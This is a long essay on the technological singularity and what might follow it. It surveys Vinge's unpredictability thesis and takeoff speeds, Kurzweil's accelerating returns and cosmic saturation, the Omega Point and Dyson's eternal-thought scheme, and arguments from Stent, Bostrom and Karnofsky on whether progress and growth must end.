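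He also asked what people would want if they could shape the transition however they liked. He answered that they would want humans to become their own successors and to treat kindly anyone who chose to stay unaltered, perhaps even giving them the appearance of commanding godlike servants. It could be "a golden age that also involved progress", unlike the one predicted by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, in which progress would end. People could live as long as they could make the universe last.

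Vinge saw a problem even in this future. A mind whose capacity never grows can't live for ever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would look "more like a repeating tape loop ...". But if the mind grows enormously, he asked, what fellow-feeling can it have for the person it used to be? Someone who wants to live for ever must therefore either repeat themselves or become somebody else. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already raised a similar dilemma about immortality.

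Vinge's figure of a few thousand years is a guess. Any finite mind must eventually repeat a state, but a brain has so many possible states that this could take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Vinge must have meant, more loosely, that a person's habits and interests would run out. How soon that happens depends on how much the person forgets and how quickly new things to do appear. If his figure is right, a mind running a million times faster than a human one would reach that point in a day or two of outside time, which may be why he expected weakly superhuman minds to "burn out" within weeks.

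The other half of the dilemma is a weaker objection to growing. Adults have little in common with the infants they once were, and few regret having grown up. In 1998 Vinge said that he could imagine living for a thousand or even ten thousand years, but that to live for a million he would have to become something much greater. "I don't object!" he added. His point was that immortality is "not quite what it might have seemed" as a goal, because someone who pursues it may no longer be the same person by the time they reach it.

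### Minds that merge and split

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than people can by speaking or writing. Pieces of a self could then be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought this would undermine ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds with limited communication between them. These changes could make the future look like a place where people "truly know one another" or like the worst case he had imagined.

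Vinge's most detailed picture of such a world is in a short essay he wrote for a 1996 science-fiction convention and attached to his 1998 replies. It draws on competition among bacteria and among companies, where the losers don't simply disappear. Bacteria exchange genetic material across very different types, so a strain that loses out can still contribute to later solutions. When companies fail, their employees and knowledge move elsewhere, and a company can also grow or shrink. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds would form to work on extremely complex problems, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of only human size, when that was more efficient.

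In Vinge's picture, the minds always have another problem and change continues with no obvious destination, so there is no finished state. How frightening the posthuman era looks depends on the analogy used. It looks frightening if the model is people's treatment of animals, but with bacteria and companies as the model, Vinge could write that it "need not be a cruel world". He thought bacteria and companies would fit better, but he gave little reason to think that networked minds would share more than they fought.

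### Slow and fast transitions

In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the change to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or even more than a century. In a 2005 talk, he shortened the hard takeoff to perhaps less than 100 hours and the soft takeoff to years. He feared a hard takeoff, especially at the end of an arms race. Two countries might each be spying on the other's secret project, with the equivalent of decades of espionage happening in the last few hours.

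Most of Vinge's friends found such a fast change unbelievable. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he defended the idea by pointing to the animals that first met human hunters. Natural selection takes many generations to adapt one animal to hunt another, but Stone Age people could learn to hunt. He also recalled that the Slammer computer worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about 20 minutes. A superhuman mind running on a network might spread as quickly.

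The futurist Max More had objected to this kind of reasoning in the 1998 discussion. He argued that a very fast thinker would still have to wait for experimental results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies to change anything physical. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The worm example doesn't really answer his objection, because the worm spread through computers and cables that were already in place, whereas a new factory has to be built. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he told More that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

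In 2005, Vinge said the slow version of the transition might take years, "perhaps even with the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate". If people could argue about whether the singularity had begun, they would have time to revise their forecasts as events unfolded, and the future would be hard to see rather than hidden behind an opaque wall. They might also never agree on when it was over, so "after the singularity" would have no clear starting date.

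### If no singularity happens

Vinge regarded the singularity as one scenario among several. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called it the most likely outcome short of catastrophe but spent the talk on the alternatives. He did so because a singularity would make long-term planning almost useless, so planning beyond the next fifty years would matter most if there wasn't one.

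Vinge's main explanation for why the Singularity might not happen is that programmers never learn to use the hardware they have. In this scenario, ever larger software projects collapse, demand for faster chips dries up, and hardware stops improving even though it has not reached a physical limit. People later call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". Vinge's half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" holds that the usefulness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would add the same amount of usefulness, so exponential growth in chips would yield only linear gains.

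Vinge never claimed the law was true, and in 1998 he had suggested a way to tell which future was coming. He would bet on failure if software remained conventional engineering, but he thought a singularity was likely if the most powerful systems came to depend on unpredictable methods like those of biology. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on data instead of programming line by line, so by his test the evidence now points towards a singularity.

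He sketched three long futures without one:

- In "A Return to MADness", the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War comes back, and environmental stress makes it more dangerous.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone enjoys a high standard of living, and society has thousands of years in which to try gentle experiments with population size and longer lives.
- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

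Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, and he urged people to settle other parts of the solar system so that one disaster could not kill everyone. Even in the Golden Age, he thought the species would probably "become something greater" after 20,000 or 50,000 years. His limit on prediction depends on when greater minds arrive, however far off that is, so he was willing to sketch tens of thousands of years without a singularity but hesitated to describe even the day after one.

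### How his novels get round the problem

Novelists still have to write about futures they can't predict. Vinge wrote in 2003 that science-fiction writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot, and his own novels use several of them.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips the Singularity. Its characters have travelled into the future inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still. Those who were inside one during the twenty-third century come out to find the Earth empty, and some 300 survivors gather about 50 million years from now. They argue over whether humanity was killed by war or aliens, or turned into something they can't recognise. The people who left latest have the best technology and can describe progress speeding up until they left. But none of them saw what came next, and the novel never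 reveals what happened.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge used imaginary physics to keep superhuman minds at a distance. The galaxy has zones that limit how intelligent anything in them can be. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where superhuman minds can't exist, and godlike "Powers" live far out in the Transcend. Most of the action takes place in between, among characters readers can understand, though one hostile Power reaches down into their region. In his 1998 replies, Vinge said he had built the zones to try out different possibilities.

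The novel also makes merging minds easy to picture. The Tines are doglike animals that are intelligent only in packs of roughly four to eight, and each pack is a single person. When one member dies and another joins, the pack becomes a partly different person. Readers can understand this easily, which suggests that an unfamiliar kind of self can still be comprehensible.

For *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), Vinge assumed that the singularity never comes. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) places the story thousands of years after hardware and software reached equilibrium. Programmers by then work largely as archaeologists, searching ancient code for something they can reuse.

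These tricks are good evidence that the aftermath is hard to narrate, but weaker evidence that it is hard to predict. A forecast, unlike a story, doesn't need characters whose motives a reader can follow.

### How much people could still predict

Yudkowsky's example of the chess computer Deep Blue is only about predicting individual moves. A club player facing a grandmaster can't predict the next move but can confidently predict who will win. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the game points over many games, and one rated 800 points above should take about 99%. A wider gap in skill makes the result easier to predict, even though the weaker player finds the stronger player's moves harder to foresee.

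This refutes the claim that greater intelligence makes everything about the future unpredictable. It is less helpful for predicting the posthuman era, because the club player knows the rules of chess and that the grandmaster wants to win, while people may not know what a superhuman mind wants or everything it can do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the 1998 commenters, thought people could work out what a superintelligence would want. Its creators would give it their values, and it would keep them unless the creators made a serious mistake. The world would then settle into whatever state contained as much as possible of the thing they valued. Bostrom's argument therefore predicts an end-state beyond the point where Vinge thought prediction failed. But it depends heavily on the creators succeeding in passing on their values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Bostrom also conceded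 that even if people knew the goal was, say, to maximise pleasure, they might be unable to calculate what the resulting universe would look like. His more general objection to Vinge is harder to answer. If nothing about the aftermath were knowable, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well, since nobody could tell which actions would help.

Physics sets some limits no matter what anyone wants. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that faster-than-light signals would allow messages to be sent into the past, which is a strong reason to think no machine will ever send such a signal. In 1982 physicists used only facts available since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover some limits on superhuman minds before any such minds exist. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point, Vinge replied that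 some supposedly immutable barriers might turn out to be human misconceptions. That possibility is a reason to hold such predictions less firmly, but people can still make them.

Vinge had once suggested that any goal a human could state, and whose success could be measured objectively, might become attainable after the Singularity. He then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" Nielsen's examples also led him to accept that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach. But most things people work for don't require faster-than-light signals, so his question still largely applies.

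Competition might be another constraint. Bostrom argued that if several independent superhuman agents existed, economics would let us predict some of their behaviour. Minds that merge and split would complicate this, because economists usually start with separate agents. But this would not make prediction impossible, since companies also merge and split, as Vinge's own comparison assumes, and economists can still say a lot about them.

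Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they already know a good deal about minds in general, so they should be able to understand a greater mind in outline even if they couldn't follow its every thought. Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he said he had been finding Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, while everything beneath it supplied extraordinarily good intuition, which is a little like how people's minds already work.

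By then Vinge was claiming only that a few more years of progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. This milder version survives all of the objections above, but it no longer rules out forecasting. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking about the aftermath, and that many of Vinge's fans even rebuked others for trying. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge answered that in a slow transition such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". Even so, he never quite gave up the strong claim. He made the comparison with opera and flatworms in a 2007 talk, and in 2008 he told Orban that he believed in the event horizon more strongly than most people did.

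In the same interview he described an objection he first heard from Moravec in 1982, at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He said the transition would be smooth and perfectly intelligible to someone taking part: "I intend to ride that curve". On this view, the limit on prediction keeps moving ahead as the participant advances.

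Vinge granted that if people became smarter along the way, his claim about the limits of present human understanding might be true but no longer matter. That depends on whether the transition is slow enough for people to enhance themselves, and on who gets to do it. Anyone who wasn't enhanced would still face those limits. Vinge thought the people who pulled ahead would probably be kinder than most past elites, but he still found the prospect unsettling.

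## Kurzweil's trend and its final epoch

Like Moravec, Kurzweil expects participants to get smarter as the world speeds up. He also disagrees with Vinge about how far ahead people can see. He admits that looking past the singularity is hard, but thinks human powers of abstraction are good enough to say something meaningful about life there. His many statements about it, including how long it might take to fill the universe with intelligence, all depend on a single claim about how progress works.

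### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the claim in roughly these steps:

1. An evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next. Better methods create the next stage sooner, so the rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources. The rate of exponential growth then rises exponentially too.
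3. Any particular method, which he calls a paradigm, provides exponential growth only until it has exhausted its potential.
4. A new paradigm then takes over, and exponential growth continues.

He applies these steps to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as its continuation. Cells took billions of years to appear and animal body plans took tens of millions, while the World Wide Web spread within a decade.

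Kurzweil's main example is computing. He counts Moore's law, the trend of engineers packing ever more transistors onto flat chips, as the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

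Sandberg gives the equations behind the first two steps. If technology advances in proportion to what the world knows, and knowledge grows in proportion to that advance, then W′ = a·W, where W is knowledge and a is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then multiplies the right-hand side by computing resources, which also grow exponentially. If knowledge starts out growing by 2% a year and resources double every ten years, knowledge will be growing by 4% a year after one decade and 64% a year after five.

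The fourth step is the weakest. Kurzweil argues that engineers look harder for a replacement when they see a paradigm nearing its end, but looking harder doesn't guarantee that one exists. Airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s, although plenty of people would pay for a quicker flight. Kurzweil could answer that his strongest claims concern information technology, and that everything of value will eventually become a form of it, but the law's scope would then depend on another forecast.

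The second step is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own later evidence. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he described the growth of computing as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" that had held for 81 years. A straight line on such a graph means a constant doubling time. In 2001, he had stressed that his machines did not lie on a straight line, because the doubling time was shrinking. If the newer description is right, the extra level of acceleration is gone, at least for computing, leaving a plain exponential curve, which has no special moment.

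### Six epochs and a ceiling

Kurzweil fits the law into a history of everything, which he divides by where the most advanced patterns of information are to be found:

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined |
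| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

Each epoch creates the tools for the next. For example, DNA produced animals with brains, and one species used its brain and thumbs to make technology. The singularity begins in the fifth epoch, and in the sixth it spreads beyond Earth.

The sixth epoch is the "ultimate destiny" that Kurzweil attaches to his "future period" of very fast but finite growth. In *The Six Epochs*, he says the law will hold locally until machine intelligence comes close to "saturating" the matter and energy nearby, meaning that it uses them for computation about as well as physics permits. After that, intelligence can grow only by spreading to new matter.

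The book's *Epilogue* (2005) opens with a remark by Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named: "No exponential is forever . . . but we can delay 'forever.'" Kurzweil estimates that the universe could support at most about 10^90 calculations per second, or perhaps 10^120 on a more speculative theory. He assumes that a human brain needs about 10^16, so the lower figure is equivalent to 10^74 brains.

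Kurzweil's account is therefore a trend with a final condition. A quantity that accelerates for billions of years and then approaches a ceiling follows something like an S-curve, though he draws only the rising part. So it is fair to ask what comes after the singularity, and also what comes after the universe is full.

### What becomes of people

In Kurzweil's account of the singularity, people merge with their machines. Robots the size of blood cells enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to outside computers. The biological part of a person's intelligence stays the same size while the nonbiological part at least doubles every year, so before long nearly all of the person's thinking happens outside the original brain. In his view, no distinction will remain between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality.

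Kurzweil still insists that the result will be human, because he defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. This convenient definition would count almost any ambitious descendant as human, however little it had in common with people alive now. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) sets his view beside that of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". People who enhanced themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. Vinge had the same worry about growing for ever. Calling the successor human doesn't settle whether it is the same person.

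Kurzweil thinks that people who refuse to merge would have devoted servants, and that satisfying these people would take only a trivial share of the new intelligence. He also thinks that preserving the whole biosphere would use less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. In one of the book's dialogues, he compares this to the way people preserve rainforests today, and an invented character called Molly replies that this is just what she was afraid of. She has a point, since using few resources makes preservation easy but doesn't give anyone a reason to do it.

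### The date has stayed the same

In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. He expects machine intelligence to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but calls that "just the precursor". In his account, the singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can't follow. He predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

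His follow-up book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both the date and the six epochs, and he told Science Friday that he was "sticking with" 2045. He repeated the date in an October 2025 lecture at MIT, described in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu carried the same forecast in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. His remarks to Fortune two months later give no date.

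Kurzweil has changed his description of the singularity more than its date. In the MIT lecture he defined it as a millionfold expansion of human intelligence by 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI". This is not necessarily a retreat from his earlier billionfold figure, which compared one year's new machines with all of humanity, whereas the millionfold figure compares people with their future selves. But he now emphasizes the merger, which can be completed, while his 2005 definition was about a pace of change that nobody unenhanced could keep up with.

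The merger also looks less certain to arrive than the machines. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, but in the 2025 lecture he put the brain robots in the 2030s. He had also expected engineers to reach human-level AI largely by working out how the brain does it, but they have made great progress by training neural networks on data, with little help from brain scans. Very capable machines may therefore exist for years before anyone can merge with them, and during those years the most advanced intelligence would not be human even by his broad definition.

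### Three hundred years to fill the universe

Kurzweil's boldest estimate, from his talk *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), is that intelligence will saturate the solar system some time in the twenty-second century. Computation can grow inwards, by using finer structures of matter, or outwards, by using more matter. He expected inward growth to become harder as the structures approached the scale of subatomic particles, which would push growth outwards.

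Kurzweil extended the same trend to the rest of the universe. Computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold per decade, so 30 decades would multiply it by 10^90. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe could hold about 10^90 bits of information, so intelligence could fill it within 300 years. The trend actually requires less time than that. Kurzweil put the world's machines in 2002 at very roughly 10^20 calculations per second, and thousandfold growth per decade from that level would reach 10^90 in about 233 years.

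The calculation doesn't explain how the intelligence would reach the matter. Kurzweil acknowledges this and calls the 300-year figure a conjecture that holds only if the speed of light turns out not to be a limit. He hopes for wormholes, shortcuts through space that general relativity seems to allow. But every known design for a traversable wormhole requires a kind of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in anything close to the amount needed.

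Without shortcuts, three centuries of travel at the speed of light would reach only a few hundred thousand stars. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion and is about 100,000 light years across. The expansion of space also carries distant galaxies away so quickly that more than nine-tenths of the observable universe is out of reach, even for a ship leaving today at the speed of light. Under present physics, then, at most a small part of the universe might wake up.

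By 2005, Kurzweil had shortened his timetable. He expected to reach the limits of computing in the solar system "within this century" and to fill the universe within a couple of centuries if wormholes worked. The first prediction is hard to reconcile with the *Epilogue*, which credits the civilisation of 2099 with 10^60 calculations per second. He estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform 10^42 calculations per second, so 10^60 would need only 10^18 kilograms. That is less than a millionth of the mass of the Earth, and nearly all of the solar system would still be "dumb" matter. The date he gave in 2002 fits these numbers better.

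Kurzweil also infers that humanity is probably the first technological civilisation. He reasons that if a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from mechanical calculators to remaking its part of the universe, and if millions of civilisations had a head start of millions of years, astronomers should see the results, but they don't. He may be right, but the lack of visible results is equally good evidence that civilisations develop calculators and never reach the sixth epoch, whether because they can't, because they die out or because they don't want to.

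### What a full universe would do next

In *The technology of universal intelligence* (What Is Enlightenment?, 2003), an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether the expansion of intelligence was an end in itself. He said this was like asking about the purpose of life. Intelligence would saturate the matter and energy in our area, he said, and "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself." The answer is half-hearted for someone who has thought about the subject for decades, and he moved on at once to how the intelligence would spread.

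Elsewhere he suggests that a universe full of mind might decide its own fate, for instance by preventing a collapse or runaway expansion that would otherwise destroy it. It might also decide whether to go on expanding. Or it might create and colonise other universes, in which case, according to the *Epilogue*, intelligence could eventually exceed any finite level.

Saving the universe is a real task, but it would either be completed or turn into maintenance. Deciding whether to expand leaves open what to do if the decision is no. Colonising other universes would remove the limit on expansion and so turn the end-state back into a trend. Kurzweil seems most comfortable with this answer. In 2026 he told Fortune that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers", a purpose that can continue only if there is always another frontier.

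Kurzweil's answer about boredom has the same gap. He accepts that living for many hundreds of years would lead to "a deep ennui" if nothing else about human life changed, but he expects no boredom because growing intelligence will bring accelerating change. That acceleration stops when the matter runs out. In the dialogue in *The Six Epochs*, Molly worries that with so much time to think she will die of boredom, and a machine from 2048 promises to make sure she doesn't. The chapter ends without explaining how.

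Kurzweil's definition of humans as the species that goes beyond its limits fails at the same point, because beings who have reached the final limit would no longer be human, unless the other universes are real.

A universe that had reached its maximum computing capacity could still be active, because a limit on capacity does not limit how long minds can use it. Minds that could perform 10^90 calculations per second would have to choose which ones to perform. Kurzweil does not explain why they would value doing so once growth, the thing he values most, had stopped.

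### An end with no "after"

Other writers have described cosmic destinations that look final from outside but might never feel final to anyone there. The best known is the Omega Point, which the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin introduced in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death. He believed that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that human minds were already forming a layer of thought around the planet. He thought these minds would eventually converge in a single unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

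The physicist Frank Tipler applied the name to an event in cosmology. He developed the idea with John Barrow in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), then at length in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). Tipler assumed that the universe would one day stop expanding and collapse. Life would have spread everywhere by then, and it would steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply more and more energy as the universe got smaller, and minds could use it to think faster and faster, without limit.

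An infinite number of thoughts can fit into a finite time if they speed up enough. Suppose a civilisation has one second left before the end. It has a million thoughts in the first half-second, another million in the next quarter, another million in the next eighth, and so on. At every moment before the end, it has had finitely many thoughts and has infinitely many still to come. This is the same hyperbolic curve as before, but Tipler thought the universe would follow it all the way.

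As Sandberg notes, the Omega Point therefore arrives after a finite time by the clock, but the minds inside never experience reaching it, and "there is literally no 'after'". Tipler thought these minds would have enough computing power to recreate everyone who had ever lived, so he presented the theory as a physical basis for resurrection.

Tipler's Omega Point depends on the universe eventually collapsing. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter, and so further away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe, which meant the expansion was speeding up. If that continues, there will be no collapse and no Omega Point. Tipler replied that life would cause the collapse by annihilating ordinary matter in a way that cancelled the energy driving the acceleration. This needs physics that nobody has observed, and few cosmologists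 took up the idea.

The question isn't completely settled. Results from the DESI galaxy survey in 2024 and 2025 hinted that the acceleration of the universe's expansion might be weakening, and some models of that weakening allow a collapse in the distant future. But weakening acceleration doesn't by itself mean the universe will collapse, and Tipler's theory also requires that life be able to steer the collapse.

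### Endless thought on a finite budget

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson assumed a universe that expands for ever and asked whether life could last as long on a finite supply of energy. The minds he imagined think more slowly as the universe cools, unlike Tipler's, which think faster as it heats up.

He assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than on what it is made of, so it could move into colder and colder bodies. He argued that the speed of thought should be proportional to temperature, and the power needed should be proportional to temperature squared. At half the temperature, a mind has half as many thoughts per year but uses only a quarter of the energy, so each thought takes half as much energy. If the temperature falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, the total number of thoughts grows without limit, as the logarithm of t, while the total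 energy used stays finite.

This simple version fails because of waste heat. Dyson calculated that the power a cold body can radiate away falls at least as fast as the cube of its temperature. The power it needs falls more slowly, so below a certain temperature a thinking body would overheat. His solution was for life to hibernate, waking for a shrinking fraction of the time, proportional to temperature, and continuing to radiate heat while asleep. The average rate of thought is then proportional to temperature squared, and the average power to temperature cubed. If the temperature falls as t^−0.4, for example, total thought is the integral of t^−0.8, which is infinite, and total energy use is the integral of t^−1.2, which is finite.

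Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could think forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000), after the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, space keeps a temperature of about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, and no body can usefully cool below it. Each thought then requires a minimum amount of energy. Acceleration also puts most of the universe's energy permanently out of reach, so the number of thoughts is finite. If a civilisation could convert the entire mass of the Sun into energy and use only the minimum needed to erase each bit of information at that temperature, it could erase about 10^100 bits.

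Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's plan would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, and running one forever uses energy too. Quantum mechanics also allows a system of fixed size only separate energy levels, so the energy it uses per thought can't keep falling indefinitely. Dyson replied that these objections were valid for life built like a digital computer, but that life might instead store information in continuously varying quantities, such as the distances between drifting particles. The debate is unresolved, but it matters less than it once did because the temperature floor in an accelerating universe would apply to both kinds of life.

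At least in mathematics, a process that ends when viewed from outside can be endless from inside, but only if thoughts speed up without limit as the end approaches. The only serious proposal for how that might happen requires a collapsing universe. Astronomers' measurements seem to indicate the reverse, a universe that lasts forever but allows only a limited number of thoughts.

Neither scheme removes the limit in Kurzweil's sixth epoch. The maximum of 10^90 calculations per second applies to the minds inside the universe as much as to anyone imagining it from outside, and those minds can't escape it by thinking faster.

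Even if Dyson's version worked, it would need growing memory as well as time and energy, because a mind with a fixed amount of memory would end up as Vinge's tape loop. Dyson saw this and wanted his descendants' memories to keep growing, but a universe already full of mind has no room for that growth.

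## Whether technological progress comes to an end

In Kurzweil's account, progress stops only when there is no more matter to fill with intelligence. In his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*, Gunther Stent expected progress to stop within a few decades because it had gone so well. Vinge hoped to improve on the golden age without progress that Stent described.

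### Stent's golden age

Dickerson and Delbruck, two Caltech professors who reviewed the book side by side, describe an argument with several strands, the main one about motivation. Stent wrote of "Faustian man", who wants power over the world, and argued that insecurity produces this drive. He thought that parents who live in safety raise children with less of this drive. Progress makes people safer, so it gradually removes the desire for more progress.

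Stent also thought the work itself was running out. Chemistry and biology had few deep problems left, or soon would. Physics had no obvious end, but experiments were becoming too expensive, and physicists were less and less sure what they were trying to find out. Mathematics was endless too, though people might not have evolved brains that could cope with future mathematics. Artists had spent centuries discarding rules and had almost none left to discard. Once science had defeated hunger, cold and disease, further research would be less and less useful.

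The resulting golden age would resemble an idealised Polynesia, with plenty of leisure and little ambition, where a few remaining Faustians kept the economy running for everyone else. Stent taught at Berkeley and saw the hippies there as a preview of this age.

Dickerson complained that Stent was inconsistent, calling chemistry a dead end because it was finite and physics a dead end because it was infinite. He also thought Stent had overlooked the closest precedent, the invention of farming around 9000 BCE. He imagined a scholar of hunting lamenting that people would lose the will to hunt once animals lived in pens. The scholar would have been right about hunting, but the farmers' surplus fed full-time craftsmen, and later cities and people who could write. Dickerson allowed that a few former hunters probably did spend their spare time idly, but most people didn't.

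Events since 1969 have mostly favoured Dickerson. Biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and have since read and edited whole genomes. Rich countries have also trained more scientists. Stent could still be right that progress will end, but wrong about when. According to Vinge, he also explicitly said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections.

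Most of Stent's reasons for expecting progress to end are about human beings. A comfortable childhood can't sap a machine's ambition, and machines may be able to do mathematics that human brains can't. Only one of his reasons, that a subject may be finite, applies to every possible mind. So the harder question is whether minds that never lost interest, and were as capable as minds can be, would eventually run out of things to invent.

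### A ceiling on capability

Bostrom calls this condition technological maturity. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be ...". Since maturity requires only coming close to the maximum, a mature civilisation could still make small improvements for ever.

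*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a reason to expect technological maturity, which it calls the "Technological Completion Conjecture". The conjecture is that if research never effectively stops, civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funding one field instead of another changes the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones are eventually obtained. Even if researchers neglected a technology for a thousand years, better instruments and theories could by then let them develop it with very little effort.

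Bostrom doesn't insist that the conjecture is true. Some technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long anyone tried, or research might continue forever without anyone developing it. Even if the conjecture is true, people could obtain a capability and choose never to use it.

He sorts humanity's possible long-run futures into four families:

- **Extinction:** humanity dies out and nothing replaces it.
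- **Recurrent collapse:** civilisation falls and recovers over and over, within a fairly narrow range of development.
- **Plateau:** technology levels off, either near its present level or moderately above it.
- **Posthumanity:** technology or the economy develops far enough to change the human condition radically, for instance by giving people a life expectancy of more than 500 years.

The name of Bostrom's third family, "plateau", is misleading here because it covers only futures that level off before the posthuman stage. Maturity is about as far as technology can go, so a plateau at that point belongs in his fourth family.

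He finds the low plateau hard to explain. Known physics doesn't seem to rule out further progress. If engineers could break the work into feasible steps, difficulty would only delay it. People might decide to stop, but every country and underground group would have to stop and not start again for tens of thousands of years. A regime with enough surveillance or mind control to guarantee that might itself count as posthuman.

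Recurrent collapse is unlikely to continue over long periods because each cycle could end in extinction or in a breakthrough to posthumanity. If the chance of either outcome is 1% per cycle, the chance that the pattern survives 500 cycles is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%. The pattern could last for ever only if the chance of it ending shrank quickly enough from one cycle to the next. Bostrom considers the low plateau slightly more likely, since a very stable political system might maintain it. Still, the longer the period, the more likely it is that civilisation will have reached either extinction or posthumanity.

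### How long growth could last

Growth in the use of resources has to end even if invention never does. Sandberg points out that because nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3 in time t, where c is the speed of light. Exponential growth eventually overtakes this volume, which grows only as the cube of time. The volume's growth rate is 3/t, so it is 3% a year after a century of expansion, 2% after 150 years and 0.3% after a thousand. A civilisation could grow faster for a while by using nearby matter it had previously left alone, but the amount of that matter is limited.

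Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, estimates how soon the limit arrives. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, then after 8,200 years it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Even this assumes that we could use every atom in the galaxy, when nobody could reach most of it in 8,200 years.

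The result barely depends on the number of atoms. At 2% growth, output multiplies by ten every 116 years, so a galaxy with a million times as many atoms would postpone the problem by only about 700 years. Halving the growth rate would roughly double the time, to 16,000 years, which is still short compared with the age of our species.

Energy would run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century. At that rate, energy use would equal the Sun's whole output within 1,400 years and the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy about 1,100 years later.

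Faster growth reaches the limit sooner, which is a problem for anyone who reads the singularity as a trend that never stops. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20. He concludes that sometime in the next 10,000 years growth must slow, quickly reach its limits or end in a collapse. If growth explodes as Good or Kurzweil imagined, the plateau should follow quite quickly.

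### Growth that needs no more matter

The light-speed argument applies directly to matter and energy. Storage has a limit too. Sandberg cites a physical bound of around 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram system about a metre in size. An ordinary one-terabyte drive today holds about 10^13 bits, but if the capacity of such drives doubled every two years, they would reach the bound in about two centuries.

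Knowledge, art and value are less clear cases. A better poem doesn't need more paper than a worse one, and many of Karnofsky's readers objected that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more resources. In his reply, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that this is conceivable. If people valued some new experience at 10^85 of today's dollars, a single person having it would make the economy the required size.

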